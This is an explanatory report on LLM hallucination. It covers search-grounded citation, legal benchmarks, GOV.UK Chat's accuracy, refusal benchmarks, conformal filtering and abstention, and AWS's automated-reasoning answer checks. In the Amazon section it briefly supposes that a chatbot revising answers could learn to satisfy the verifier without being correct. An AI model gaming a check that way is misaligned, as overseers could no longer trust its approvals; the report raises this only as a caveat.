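| GPT-5.2 with reasoning | 34% → 36% | 75% → 53% | 74% → 49% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 45% → 33% | 84% → 30% | 86% → 29% |

Search helped a great deal with papers and guidelines. In law, it helped Claude somewhat and GPT-5.2 not at all. Search had less to add there because many of the legal questions came from bar exams or asked about general rules, and models can partly answer such questions from memory. These rates are per claim, so they are not comparable with the Stanford rates, which are per answer.

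Search mostly corrected faulty references. On research papers, the share of GPT-5.2's claims with a faulty reference fell from 28% to 6%, but the cited source still failed to support 52% of its claims. One reason is that the models could not open PDF files from the links they found, so they often cited papers they had not read in full. For Claude, unsupported claims fell from 84% to 30%. Fan and colleagues think the two models' choice of sources explains much of the difference, since Claude cited more encyclopedias and GPT-5.2 more research papers. Encyclopedia articles are easier to open and read, though a specialist might prefer the papers.

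Between 3% and 20% of the incorrect references in a model's first reply also appeared again later in the conversation. A check before each reply would help, because a false citation that never enters the conversation can't cause errors later.

Newer models do much better when they start with the right documents. Harvey, a legal AI company, has a set of 120 private tasks that ask for complete pieces of legal work. A similar public task has the model review a company's contracts before a takeover and write a report. In Artificial Analysis' *Harvey LAB-AA v1.1 Benchmark*, three AI judges grade the work against a list of criteria. A separate check compares it with the source documents, and a single material hallucination (one that would mislead the reader on a point of substance) reduces the score for the task to zero. These were some of the results in early December 2026, all at maximum effort:

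| Model | Score | Criteria met | Material hallucinations per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Astra for Law 6.2 | 20.8% | 94.4% | 0.03 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 15.0% | 93.8% | 0.06 |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 8.9% | 96.0% | 1.68 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 7.2% | 91.0% | 0.75 |

Astra for Law, an OpenAI model, had about one material hallucination in every 33 tasks, so hallucinations can explain only about three of the 79 points it lost. It lost nearly all the rest by failing at least one criterion on a long list. Meta's Muse Spark met more of the criteria than any other model in the top fifteen, but it averaged more than one material hallucination per task, which is probably why it lost most of its credit.

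All the models had the same documents for each task, yet their hallucination rates differed by a factor of more than 50, so supplying the right text does not prevent hallucination by itself. For the best models, though, the greater risk in this kind of work is now an incomplete or otherwise faulty report. A check for unsupported claims cannot detect that a report has left out a contract clause.

### GOV.UK Chat in public use

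The Government Digital Service has published more about its chatbot's accuracy and unanswered questions than most companies do about theirs. It built the first prototype in 2023. In the first trial, nearly 70% of users found the answers useful, but the answers were not accurate enough for the government's website, and the team saw a few hallucinations (*The findings of our first generative AI experiment*, 2024). Some questions went unanswered because the relevant page was too long for the system. Splitting pages into passages avoids this, but it can separate a rule from its exceptions.

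Two public pilots followed, with more than 10,000 users and 26,000 questions. The Government Digital Service's *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) reports that accuracy rose from 76% in the earliest measurement to 90%. The chatbot now answers 88% of the questions within its scope. If the 90% refers to the answers it gives, it answers about 79 of every 100 such questions accurately and 9 inaccurately, and leaves 12 unanswered.

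Not all of the 9 are hallucinations. The assessors count an answer as accurate only if it meets all the standards for published government content, and many of the failed answers covered only part of the question. The service also says that its chatbot scores higher on government questions than popular AI assistants, but gives no figures for those assistants.

The 88% excludes questions outside the chatbot's scope, and the service has not said how many such questions people ask. By May 2026, GOV.UK Chat drew on 80,000 pages of guidance out of the 700,000 pages on the site (Trendall, 2026, *AI chatbot fully integrated into GOV.UK app*). Those 80,000 do not include the manuals of HMRC, the tax authority, which explain the rules in more detail (Tax Adviser, 2026, *The new GOV.UK chatbot*). The chatbot also does not give advice or look up a person's own records, although some users in the pilots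 wanted an adviser who could see their details.

The chatbot still draws only on GOV.UK documents, but its audience has grown. A 2024 pilot was aimed at people running businesses. In May 2026, after a quiet release in March, the service officially launched the chatbot for everyone who uses the GOV.UK app. There was no website version at launch, so people without a suitable smartphone could not use it (the Government Digital Service's *Answers in seconds, 24/7* (2026)).

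A person who gets no answer from the chatbot may well phone a government call centre instead, adding to its workload. According to Trendall, some of these centres take around 100,000 calls a day, and DSIT believes the chatbot could handle up to half of them.

Checking answers before release also makes users wait. An answer takes 10.7 seconds on average, and users were more satisfied when the team simulated faster ones. Most chatbots display each word as the model produces it. Users liked this when the service tried it, but it would require redesigning some of the safeguards, presumably because a check on the whole answer can't finish until the model has finished writing.

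Outside testers have found errors that the overall accuracy figure does not reveal. In May 2026, the Low Incomes Tax Reform Group (LITRG), a UK body that explains tax to people on low incomes, asked the chatbot common tax questions and described the results in *The new GOV.UK chatbot* (2026). The chatbot correctly explained that £5,000 of bank interest does not by itself require a tax return. But it also said that no capital gains tax would be due if someone gave a house to their sister. Tax law generally treats such a gift as a sale at market value, so there may be tax to pay.

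Another answer was wrong only for some people. The chatbot replied "No" when asked whether someone with a pension of £33,000 had to repay a winter heating payment. The rule depends on total taxable income, with a threshold of £35,000, so someone with that pension and £3,000 of other taxable income would have to repay. The answer then suggested checking the threshold, but a hurried reader might stop at the first word. LITRG thinks accuracy on tax is below 90%, though it asked far fewer questions than the government did. The consumer group Which? also got a tax answer that was technically correct but left out important details, such as the limits on deducting mortgage interest.

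A link to official guidance can make such errors more harmful by making the answer seem more reliable than it is. The Government Digital Service's *How we're designing GOV.UK Chat* (2024) reports that some users in earlier research believed the answers could not be wrong because the information came from GOV.UK. The designers responded by explaining hallucination to new users. That may make people more careful, but someone who doesn't know the tax rules will still have trouble noticing a missing condition.

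### When the documents do not contain the answer

A system tied to documents depends on the model recognising when the passages are insufficient. *RefusalBench* (2025) tests this by altering passages to introduce a particular kind and degree of uncertainty. The model may use common sense and basic arithmetic, but it must answer only if the passages alone support a complete answer. Otherwise, it must reply only with a code that identifies the problem, so a partial answer counts as a failure. The designers of GOV.UK Chat chose to allow partial answers, because a user who asks about three benefits may still want to hear about the two that the guidance covers.

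Recognising a gap is harder when the model runs its own searches and has to combine several facts. *HopRefusalBench* (2026) covers questions like "Which university did the architect of the town's library attend?" To answer this, the model has to identify the town, the library, the architect and the university, in that order. The question might have no answer because the town has no library, or because the user did not say which town. The benchmark varies the cause of the problem and places it at the start, middle or end of the chain.

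The best of ten models scored only 42.9% on correct refusals when it could search. Problems at the start or in the middle of the chain were harder than those at the end, though noticing a problem early would save all the later searches. Many models kept searching after finding decisive evidence that the question had no answer. Some then made up an answer, and others used up their searches without reaching a decision.

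Search also made models less likely to refuse, and it led them to abandon correct refusals more often than to make new ones. A model without documents may refuse a question about an unfamiliar person, but a search gives it several pages about people with similar names. Fan and colleagues found a related pattern when they asked models short questions without supplying documents: the models were more likely to abstain on invented artworks and papers than on obscure real ones. A little relevant information seems to encourage guessing, whether it comes from training or from a search.

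When the models in *HopRefusalBench* refused, they usually gave the right reason, so the main difficulty was deciding to refuse. Similarly, models in the earlier studies showed signs of recognising that a question was unanswerable but answered it anyway. Simply training models to refuse more often could make them refuse questions they should answer, as happened in the *DeclineCraft* tests.

Every model did best on questions with false premises and worst on questions that lacked a necessary detail. The Stanford study also found that legal tools handled false premises relatively well. False premises may be easier because the model can find a document that contradicts them, but it can't look up which town the user meant or how much other income a pensioner has.

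For these questions, the system can ask the user a clarifying question instead of refusing. The Government Digital Service added this feature after noticing in its first pilot that some people got no answer because of how they had phrased their question. Asking about other income would have settled the winter heating case, but the chatbot would first have had to detect that the answer depended on that income.

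## Filtering answers to a guaranteed error rate

The Government Digital Service measured GOV.UK Chat's accuracy after building it. A developer may prefer to choose the error rate first and let the system withhold as much as needed to meet it. Conformal prediction, a statistical method, does this by using labelled examples to set a threshold. Its mathematical guarantee holds for any model and any confidence score, though a poor score makes the system withhold more.

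The method relies on a fact about ranks. Suppose a developer has 99 questions with known answers and gives each an error score for how badly the model did on it. If these questions and a new one were equally likely to come in any order, the new question's score is equally likely to have any rank among the 100, so it has a 90% chance of being among the 90 smallest. The developer cannot know this score, because nobody has checked the new answer, but does know there is a 90% chance that it is no larger than the 90th smallest of the other 99 scores.

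Statisticians call this condition exchangeability. It means that shuffling the 99 calibration questions, which have known answers, together with the new one would not change any probabilities. It holds if all 100 questions come at random from the same pool. It fails if the calibration questions came from last year's customers and this year's customers ask about different things.

Conformal prediction usually outputs a set of possible answers that contains the right one with a chosen probability. That works for multiple-choice questions, but nobody can list every possible sentence. In *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, Mohri and Hashimoto (2024) avoid the need for a list by deleting details from the answer, a method they call conformal factuality. Deleting details widens the set of possibilities because a vague answer is true in more circumstances than a specific one.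 For example, "Lincoln was born in Kentucky" is true if he was born at Sinking Spring Farm in Hodgenville or anywhere else in the state.

### Deleting claims until only true ones remain

The method has six steps:

1. A model answers each calibration question, and a program splits each answer into separate claims.
2. The program gives every claim a confidence score, for example by counting how many of five further answers to the same question support it.
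3. People label each claim true or false.
4. For each answer, the developer finds the lowest threshold that leaves only true claims.
5. The developer sorts these thresholds and picks one near the top as the working threshold. With n calibration answers and a permitted error rate α, it is number (n + 1)(1 − α) from the bottom, rounded up.
6. When a new question arrives, the system deletes every claim that scores below the working threshold and merges the rest into a reply.

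Suppose one calibration answer has five claims with scores of 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1, and those scoring 3 and 1 are false. The threshold for this answer must be just above 3 to remove both false claims, which also removes the true claim scoring 2. With 99 calibration answers and a permitted error of 10%, the threshold applied to new answers is the 90th smallest of the 99 thresholds, since (99 + 1) × 0.9 = 90. For an error of 5%, it would be the 95th.

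The rule also requires at least 19 calibration answers for a permitted error rate of 5%, and at least 99 for 1%. With only 18 answers and a 5% rate, the formula selects the 19th of 18 thresholds, which does not exist, so the system must delete everything.

If the calibration questions and the new one are exchangeable, the probability that the filtered answer contains no false claim is at least 1 − α. Mohri and Hashimoto also prove that this probability is at most 1 − α + 1/(n + 1) if no thresholds are tied. With 99 calibration questions (n = 99) and a permitted error of 10% (α = 0.1), it is therefore between 90% and 91%.

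The guarantee applies to whole answers. An answer fails if it contains one or more claims that are false according to the labels. An answer with no claims left after filtering counts as a success.

The probability is also an average over all the calibration sets the developer might have drawn. A developer has only one, and the probability for that set may be above or below the average. When Mohri and Hashimoto calibrated on 25 answers, the share of fully correct answers varied between random splits of the data with a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points. With 99 examples and a 90% target, the variation due to the calibration set would be about 3 points.

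### How much text survives

Mohri and Hashimoto tested the method on GPT-4 with 50 questions from each of three sets. They labelled the claims themselves because they had found many errors in crowd workers' labels. On short biographies, fewer than a third of the unfiltered answers were free of false claims. Filtering raised this to about 80% and removed around half of the claims. On Google search queries and mathematics problems, about three quarters of the answers were correct before filtering. Filtering raised this by about 15 percentage points and removed a quarter of the claims for the search queries and a tenth for the mathematics problems.

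A filtered answer can still be useful. In a problem that required adding three powers of the imaginary number i, GPT-4 evaluated one of them wrongly. The filter deleted that step and kept the other two, so the reader had one step left to do. But the filter removed everything from a biography of a Colombian high jumper, and the system replied that it was uncertain about the details and recommended a search engine.

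Stricter guarantees remove more of the answer. In *Large language model validity via enhanced conformal prediction methods*, Cherian, Gibbs and Candès (2024) asked GPT-3.5-Turbo how often people need a shingles vaccine. At a guaranteed level of 90%, the filter removed nearly the whole answer. Across their medical questions, the same level kept an average of 24% of the claims when the filter used a score based on repeated sampling, and 39% after the researchers trained a better combination of scores.

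They also tried fixing the amount of text kept instead of the error rate. For each question, their method chooses a reliability level that should keep at least 70% of the claims, then tells the user that level, stated as the probability that the answer contains no false claim. It kept almost all of the shingles answer, with a stated probability of 63%. The stated probabilities ranged from about 50% to 85% and matched how often the answers were free of false claims. A patient would know that more than a third of such answers contain an error, but not which sentences might be wrong.

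Newer models have the same problem. Rehman and Yeh (2026), in *Adaptive Retrieval, Selective Answers*, let OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna search Wikipedia up to three times per question, then filtered its answers. HotpotQA questions require facts from more than one page, and Natural Questions are real search queries.

| Questions | Target | Answers with any claims left | Claims kept | Fully supported, among answers with claims left |
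|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | No filter | 100% | 100% | 85% |
| | 90% | 74% | 70% | 89% |
| | 95% | 51% | 43% | 96% |
| HotpotQA | No filter | 100% | 100% | 81% |
| | 90% | 80% | 62% | 89% |
| | 95% | 36% | 24% | 95% |
| Natural Questions | No filter | 100% | 100% | 65% |
| | 90% | 51% | 36% | 85% |
| | 95% | 17% | 11% | 89% |

At the 95% target, the filter emptied the answers to five out of six questions in Natural Questions. Only 35% of the unfiltered answers contained an unsupported claim, so the filter emptied at least 48 fully supported answers out of every 100. Among the non-empty answers, 11% contained an unsupported claim, more than twice the 5% a user might expect. The guarantee allows this because every empty answer counts as a success.

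Part of the loss comes from the score, which multiplies how closely a document matches the search by how closely the claim matches the document. A false birthplace may match a page about Lincoln's birth almost as well as the true one. The small calibration sets also contribute. With 30 examples and a 95% target, the formula picks the highest of the 30 thresholds, so the highest-scoring unsupported claim in the calibration set determines how much text every later user sees. A larger set would make the threshold less dependent on one bad claim.

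An earlier test by the same researchers on older models gave similar results. In *Conformal Factuality Control for Multi-Hop Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Rehman and Yeh (2026) found that between 10% and 51% of answers had at least one claim left at the 95% target.

In *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) used language models of different sizes to score claims and found no consistent benefit from size. A much smaller model, trained only to judge whether one text supports another, did as well or better on biographies. They also point out that a filter can only delete claims, so no threshold will produce an answer that was missing from the draft. An answer can also pass because it has become too general to be wrong. According to *Two-Sided Conformal Evidence Sets for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026), raising the threshold is not enough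 to compensate for an unreliable scorer.

### Abstaining on quotations of the Qur'an and Hadith

A one-line answer can't be trimmed, so the system must either release it or withhold it. *Conformal abstention* calibrates that decision, and *Mitigating LLM Hallucinations via Conformal Abstention* (2024) is an early example. *Geometry-Calibrated Conformal Abstention for Language Models* (2026) objects that earlier work limited the joint probability that a system answers and is wrong. A system that answers 20 out of 100 questions and gets 10 wrong meets a 10% limit of that kind, although half of its answers are false. Users need to know how often the system is right when it does answer, and the newer method aims to guarantee that rate.

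*When the Model Shouldn't Cite* (Rushdi, Khan and Akengin) also limits the error rate among released answers, in a subject where errors are especially serious. Language models sometimes misquote verses of the Qur'an and Hadiths, which are reports of the words and deeds of the Prophet Muhammad. *IslamicEval 2025* (Mubarak, Malhas and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition that tests how well systems deal with these errors. Every entry had to label every quoted passage, even when its confidence was low. Rushdi and colleagues added the option to abstain, without retraining any model.

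The researchers combined seven sets of model outputs, some already public and others from their own runs of models from different families. Each passage's score is the amount of disagreement with the majority, and the system abstains when the score is high. Seven outputs allow only a few different scores, so there are few thresholds to choose from.

To choose a threshold, Rushdi and colleagues used a 60/40 calibration split of the labelled passages and a Clopper-Pearson upper bound, which allows for luck in a small sample. Suppose a threshold releases 100 calibration passages and three of the labels are wrong. The observed error rate is 3%, but the true rate could be higher. The 95% upper bound is the highest true rate that would still give three or fewer errors at least 5% of the time, which is 7.6%. Trying several thresholds gives more chances of a lucky result, so they made the bound stricter.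 A developer can't certify a low error rate this way with a small sample. Certifying a rate below 5% would take at least 59 released passages, even if none had errors.

When the system abstained on 44% of the passages in the competition's development set, it labelled the rest with 94% accuracy. Its coverage was 56% and its selective error rate 6%, so out of every 100 passages it labelled about 53 correctly and 3 wrongly. It needed to abstain on only 14% to exceed the leaderboard score used for comparison.

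The bound certifies only the region around 44% abstention, so the more convenient setting of 14% abstention has no guarantee. Because the labels for the competition's official test are not public, Rushdi and colleagues could not confirm the result there or compare their system directly with the other entries. A 6% error rate may also be too high for scripture, since they consider fabricated sacred text worse than ordinary hallucination.

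The certificate also would not cover a chatbot's explanation of a verse, or quotations unlike those in the calibration set. Checking for agreement among the seven models would also miss a misquotation that all of them had learned. The Qur'an has a fixed text, so a program could compare each quotation directly with the original. Hadiths are harder to check this way because different collections can record the same report in different words.

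### One guarantee, several subjects

The narrow subject is a strength in one respect, because conformal guarantees hold only on average. Suppose a chatbot gets equal numbers of questions about two subjects and has an overall guarantee that 90% of its answers are fully correct. Because both subjects share one threshold, the chatbot could meet this guarantee with 98% fully correct answers in one subject and 82% in the other. Users asking about the second subject would get answers containing false claims nine times as often.

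Cherian and colleagues found such a gap in biographies written by GPT-3.5-Turbo. They grouped people by how often readers viewed their Wikipedia pages. With a single threshold for all groups, the error rate was higher for biographies of less-viewed people, who probably appeared less in the training text.

Their solution lets the threshold depend on the group, so that the guarantee holds within every group the developer names in advance. The filter then evens out the error rates by keeping more claims about well-known people and fewer about obscure ones, much as in the earlier example of two subjects. The scores for this task were so weak that a target of no false claims would have removed too much, so Cherian and colleagues set the main target at no more than three false claims per biography.

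An error rate cannot be guaranteed for each individual question without strong assumptions about the data. *Multi-LLM Adaptive Conformal Inference for Reliable LLM Responses* (2026) works within this limit and also gives its guarantees by group. *Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Improving Factuality of Generations by Large Language Models* (2026) trains a program to predict a suitable threshold from each prompt, then corrects all the predictions with one calibrated number. This may even out the errors across prompts, but a single calibrated number can guarantee only an average error rate.

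Guarantees for each group also need labelled examples from every group. Among the biographies, the smallest group made up 1.5% of the data, or fewer than 90 of the 5,890 calibration examples. A chatbot that covered the 42 topics in AA-Omniscience would need 4,158 calibration answers at 99 per topic, and someone who knew the topic would have to check every claim in them.

Researchers often avoid this cost by having a language model do the labelling. Cherian and colleagues did so for both the medical questions and the biographies, and so did Rehman and Yeh. The guarantee then covers only what the labelling model counts as an error. If that model labels a common misconception as true, the filter will let it through.

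### When the questions or the model change

A group guarantee still assumes that new questions resemble the calibration questions within each group. Chen and colleagues tested the effect of mismatched calibration data by filtering answers from small open models, using either 50 examples from the same model or the examples that Mohri and Hashimoto had labelled, which came from GPT-4. With the GPT-4 examples, the share of fully correct answers could fall below the target, especially at strict settings and most clearly in mathematics. Some methods of scoring claims met the target but deleted many more true claims, and methods that met it with one model did not always do so with another.

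In a second test, they replaced some of the true claims in the answers with plausible false ones. The share of fully correct answers dropped sharply as the number of false claims grew. Calibrating on answers with the same proportion of planted errors brought the share back to the target, but left many more answers empty. If the calibration set contained too few planted errors, the share stayed below the target. A developer would therefore have to know in advance roughly how often the model will be misled. All of these tests supplied the model with suitable reference text, so they do not cover cases where a search fails to find it.

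Changing a model's settings can invalidate the calibration even if the questions stay the same. *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift* (2026) changed only the randomness setting or the numerical precision, which companies often lower to save money. Across eight small models and four question sets, tests that calibrated and evaluated the system with the same settings substantially overstated how reliable it would be after such a change. A company that updates its chatbot every few weeks would have to recalibrate each time, and may need new labels because the new model makes different claims.

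*Domain-Shift-Aware Conformal Prediction for Large Language Models* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2025) reduces the need for new labels by reweighting the existing calibration examples. The method needs only a batch of new questions, without answers. A program learns to tell the new questions from the calibration questions, and calibration examples that look more like the new questions get more weight. For example, if tax questions make up 40% of the calibration set but 80% of the new questions, each tax example counts double and every other example counts a third.

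Lin and colleagues tested this method on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions in many subjects. It kept closer to the promised error rate than ordinary conformal prediction did, especially when the subjects differed greatly. They used it to produce sets of possible answers, so the result does not show how well it would work for deleting claims from prose.

Reweighting of this kind generally assumes that the model is as likely to be right on a tax question now as it was on a similar one during calibration. A change in tax law could make that assumption false even if the questions look the same. Reweighting also needs some calibration examples that resemble the new questions. If a chatbot calibrated on tax starts getting questions about drug doses, there may be almost no such examples, in which case someone with medical knowledge will have to label new ones.

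## Checking answers against written rules at Amazon

A company that answers questions about its own policies may not need a large set of labelled answers, because the written policies already determine which answers are right. Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing business, sells a tool that checks answers against such policies. The tool became generally available in August 2025, according to AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks is now available in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* (2025). Bedrock is AWS's service for running language models, and Guardrails is its set of filters.

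Amazon's check uses language models only to translate the policy and the answer into formal logic. A conventional program called a solver then works out whether the answer follows from the policy. GOV.UK Chat also checks each draft before release, but it relies on a language model to judge the draft, and the model can get it wrong.

### From a leave policy to a result

The process has five steps, which An, Bayless and colleagues describe in *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification*:

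1. A language model splits the policy document into passages and turns each one into variables and rules. Software then merges them into a single set.
2. People at the company can review, test and correct the rules. This step is optional.
3. When a chatbot drafts an answer, three language models separately translate the question and answer into premises (facts about the user's situation) and claims (what the answer asserts).
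4. If the translations disagree in meaning, the system reports that the text is ambiguous.
5. If they agree, the solver tests the claims against the rules.

AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks concepts* gives a rule about parental leave, which is the first of the two below. The second is invented.

1. If an employee is full-time and has worked for more than 12 months, the employee is eligible for parental leave.
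2. If an employee has worked for 12 months or less, the employee is not eligible.

In the logical language, the first rule is `(=> (and isFullTime (> tenureMonths 12)) eligibleForParentalLeave)`. Suppose four employees ask whether they can take parental leave, and the chatbot answers yes to each.

| What the employee has said | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Full-time, 18 months' service | Valid | Rule 1 proves the answer |
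| Full-time, 8 months' service | Invalid | Rule 2 contradicts the answer |
| Two years' service | Satisfiable | The answer is right for a full-time employee, but the rules do not settle it for a part-time one |
| Full-time, worked 10 months, left, came back 5 months ago | Ambiguous translation | One model may count 15 months' service and another 5 |

For the first employee, the solver looks for a situation in which both rules hold and the employee is full-time with 18 months' service but not eligible. No such situation exists, so the answer is valid. For the second, no situation exists in which the answer is true. For the third, the solver finds situations in which the answer is true and others in which it is false, and returns an example of each. The chatbot can use these examples to revise its answer to "yes, if you are full-time", which is valid.

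The fourth case needs a better variable description. AWS considers these descriptions the most important factor in accurate translation. Its recommended description of `tenureMonths` counts only continuous employment, so the value would be 5 and the answer would be invalid.

The solver also applies rules more literally than most people do. Suppose the chatbot tells a part-time employee with two years' service that they are not eligible for leave. Someone reading the handbook would probably agree, since a sentence granting leave to full-time employees suggests that others don't get it. But neither rule excludes this employee, so the result is again "satisfiable". The answer won't pass until someone adds a third rule about part-time staff.

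This literalness helps when several conditions interact. An and colleagues describe a park where seniors get a discount and visitors can buy credit for less than its face value, but using credit reduces the discount. A senior with $35.40 asks whether that is enough to get in during the low season, and the chatbot wrongly says no. Entry costs $35.75 without credit, but buying $15 of credit for $9 lowers the total to $35.34. Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Opus 4.1, both now old models, accepted the chatbot's answer, while the solver found the cheaper combination.

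Comparing three translations tests for agreement, like the test on SimpleQA, and also misses mistakes the models share. Its advantage is that a solver can determine exactly whether two formulas mean the same thing, even when the models wrote them very differently.

### What the 99% measures

In its 2025 announcement, AWS promises "up to 99% accuracy at detecting correct responses from LLMs". It shortened the claim in the headline of its launch post, *Minimize AI hallucinations and deliver up to 99% verification accuracy* (2025), and repeated it in June 2026 in *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails adds automated reasoning checks in Sydney* (2026). A customer could easily take the claim to mean that the check recognises 99 out of 100 correct answers. Neither the 2025 announcement nor the 2026 one gives the data behind the figure.

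The closest published result came three months after the release. Bayless, Buliani and colleagues (2025) reported "soundness" above 99% in the first version of the paper by An and colleagues. The later version gives the full counts, and in its main test the check passed only 15% of the correct answers.

An and colleagues started from ConditionalQA, a set of questions about policy documents whose answers often hold only under stated conditions. They kept 377 correct answers and added 186 examples that should not pass. Of the added examples, 112 contradicted the policy, 56 left out a necessary condition, 4 combined contradictory conditions, and 14 answered questions that the document does not cover. They ran each example three times, which gave 1,689 decisions.

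| | Passed | Not passed |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 169 | 962 |
| Wrong or incomplete answers | 10 | 548 |

In this paper, soundness is the share of all decisions that are not wrong approvals, or 1 − 10/1,689 = 99.4%. A program that rejected every answer would score 100%. The solver is sound in the usual, stricter sense, but the whole system, including translation, is not.

An and colleagues chose the measure because their customers run chatbots with thousands of conversations a day and want to know the chance that any one request gets a wrong approval. They acknowledge that the measure rewards abstention, and they also report the share of correct answers that pass the check, which AWS's announcements leave out.

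The selective error rate matters more to someone reading an approved answer. Ten of the 179 approved answers (5.6%) were wrong or incomplete, down from 33% before the check. Coverage was 11%. Accuracy in the usual sense for a classifier, the proportion of decisions that were right, was 42%.

The error rate among approved answers also depends on how often the chatbot is right. If a chatbot were right 90% of the time and the check passed the same shares of right and wrong answers as in the test, only about 1.3% of the approved answers would be wrong. The check would still withhold 85% of the correct answers.

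Other methods in the same test passed far more correct answers. The last column is calculated from the other two.

| Check | Correct answers passed | Wrong or incomplete answers passed | Errors among passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon's check, three translations | 169 (15%) | 10 | 5.6% |
| Amazon's check, one translation | 317 (28%) | 27 | 7.8% |
| LINC | 75 (7%) | 1 | 1.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 as judge, with extended thinking | 622 (55%) | 49 | 7.3% |
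| SelfCheckGPT | 976 (86%) | 118 | 10.8% |

LINC also translates text into logic and uses a solver, but it failed to formalise 696 of the 1,689 cases. SelfCheckGPT checks whether several responses agree. Requiring three translations to agree stopped 17 wrong approvals but lost 148 correct answers, almost nine for each wrong approval stopped.

Amazon's check approves 453 fewer correct answers than the Claude judge and 39 fewer wrong ones. That tradeoff is worthwhile only if a wrong answer does more than about 12 times as much harm as a correct one does good. At a penalty that high, LINC scores better than both, so on these figures Amazon's check is not the best choice at any penalty. But LINC's lead depends on a single wrong approval, and all these counts are rough. Because each example ran three times, the ten wrong approvals may come from as few as four examples.

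Amazon's check lists the rules that prove each answer it approves, so an auditor can verify the proof independently. The table leaves out this benefit. A language model acting as judge can only offer its own explanation, which may be plausible but wrong, just as the answer may be.

The test was also harder than normal use is supposed to be, because nobody had reviewed the automatically generated rules. But An and colleagues made the bad answers mechanically, for example by deleting a condition or turning a yes into a no, and they acknowledge that real chatbot errors may look different.

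### Reviewing the rules and revising the answers

Human review of the rules improved the check in a small test on Ryanair's refund policy. With unreviewed rules, the check passed 11 of 44 correct answers and 2 of 18 bad ones. After several hours of work on the rules, it passed 20 correct answers and no bad ones. About two-thirds of the test cases had played a part in the review, so the second result probably slightly overstates the check's accuracy. Even if all 18 bad cases had been new, passing none of them would be consistent with a true pass rate for bad answers as high as 15%.

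The reviewers found that automatic translation repeatedly made the same mistake. The policy first states that passengers who did not take a flight that operated get no refund, then lists exceptions. The language model turned the first statement into a rule without exceptions. When a chatbot correctly answered that a passenger who had been denied boarding could get a refund, one rule allowed the refund and another prohibited it. The system labeled this result "impossible" and identified both rules, so the reviewers could see what to fix.

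Other problems were in the policy itself. It offers a possible refund for delays of at least five hours, but does not make clear whether passengers who flew anyway can claim it. Someone at the airline has to decide this, because no translator can.

AWS has since automated part of this work. AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails add new policy refinement workflows* (2026) describes one tool that changes a policy until it passes the customer's tests and another that rewrites variable descriptions to reduce ambiguity. A policy that passes every test can still misstate the document on points no test covers, so the customer needs a good set of tests.

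An and colleagues argue that withholding a correct answer is not a failure, because the chatbot can then revise the answer or pass the question to a person. They tested revision on reviewed policies from six businesses. After three rounds of revision, the share of answers that passed rose from 9% to 46%. Most of the gain came from "satisfiable" answers, which lacked a condition that the chatbot could add. Within five rounds, 69% of these passed, compared with 25% of the answers with ambiguous translations.

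These percentages count approvals by the same check that guided the revisions, so a chatbot might in principle learn to satisfy the check without being right. The 14 questions that the documents don't answer provide some independent evidence. After up to ten rounds of revision, Amazon's check approved an answer to one of them, while a panel of three language-model judges approved answers to nine and three other methods approved answers to all 14. But Amazon's check still approved only 24% of all the answers in that test.

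Each check takes 5 to 15 seconds on average. A chatbot that revises an answer three times needs four checks, so the user could wait up to a minute for the checks, plus the time needed to write the revisions. More than half of the answers on the six business policies would still go to a person or get a caveat.

### What the check ignores

Most of the limits AWS documents concern the policy. The check works only in US English, according to AWS's *What are Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails?* A source document can have up to 50,000 characters, or roughly 8,000 words, though customers can split a longer one and merge the results. AWS also advises limiting each policy to one domain, such as finance or human resources. A guardrail can hold at most two policies, according to AWS's *GuardrailAutomatedReasoningPolicyConfig*, so an assistant that covers many departments would need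 several guardrails. The two June 2026 announcements added a region and the refinement tools but did not lift any of these limits.

Splitting a long document doesn't reduce the work of reviewing it. An and colleagues formalised 274 pages of a real policy into 1,968 variables and 1,467 rules. More variables also make each check slower.

The solver has trouble with non-linear arithmetic, such as exponents and irrational numbers, and may run out of time or report that the problem is too complex. For example, it can easily check a rule that requires a co-signer for loans above $500,000, but it could fail on a rule about compound interest over a variable number of years.

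The most important limit is that the check covers only what the policy's variables can express. AWS gives the example of a student who says, "I can submit my homework late because I have a fake doctor's note." If the policy allows late homework with a doctor's note but has no variable for whether the note is genuine, the check may find the statement valid. It will probably list the fake note among the parts it could not translate, but the developer has to write software to read that list.

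An overall result can hide claims that the system could not translate. AWS's *Integrate Automated Reasoning checks in your application* includes sample code that combines the findings on an answer by keeping the most serious one. The code ranks "no translation" as less serious than "valid". An answer with one proven claim and one untranslated claim therefore gets the overall result "valid".

If no part of an answer matches the policy's variables, AWS suggests either showing the answer unchecked or using another filter. With the first option, an HR chatbot could still answer a question about tax, but the answer would not be checked against the HR rules. If the developer withholds such answers instead, the chatbot can answer only questions that the rules cover. The developer must decide because the check returns findings but never blocks an answer. A developer can also skip the check by accident,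 because in two of the three ways of calling it, text without the right tags goes unchecked and produces no error message.

Greenlight, a newer AWS product, uses automated reasoning to block AI agents' tool calls that break a company's rules, as Pogorelec (2026) reports in *AWS Greenlight uses math to stop AI agents from breaking company rules*. A tool call is a structured command, such as one to refund a certain amount to a certain account, so it should need less translation than a paragraph of advice. Someone still has to formalise the company's rules.

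### Subjects without explicit rules

AWS tells financial companies that automated reasoning needs precise, formal rules and does not suit subjective decisions that require human judgement. Writing such a decision in logic doesn't remove the judgement. Suppose a leave policy grants extra days for "a compelling reason". A developer can add a variable, `hasCompellingReason`, and a rule that grants the days when it is true. The solver will apply the rule correctly, but a language model has to decide whether a cousin's wedding is a compelling reason when it translates the text into logic, and the solver can't check that decision.

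The method is also unsuited to many factual questions, because no rule determines facts such as a stranger's birthday or the years in which Santa Anna was vice president. A developer could enter every such fact by hand, but the check would then be little more than a database lookup. The method suits questions whose answers follow from a limited set of agreed rules.

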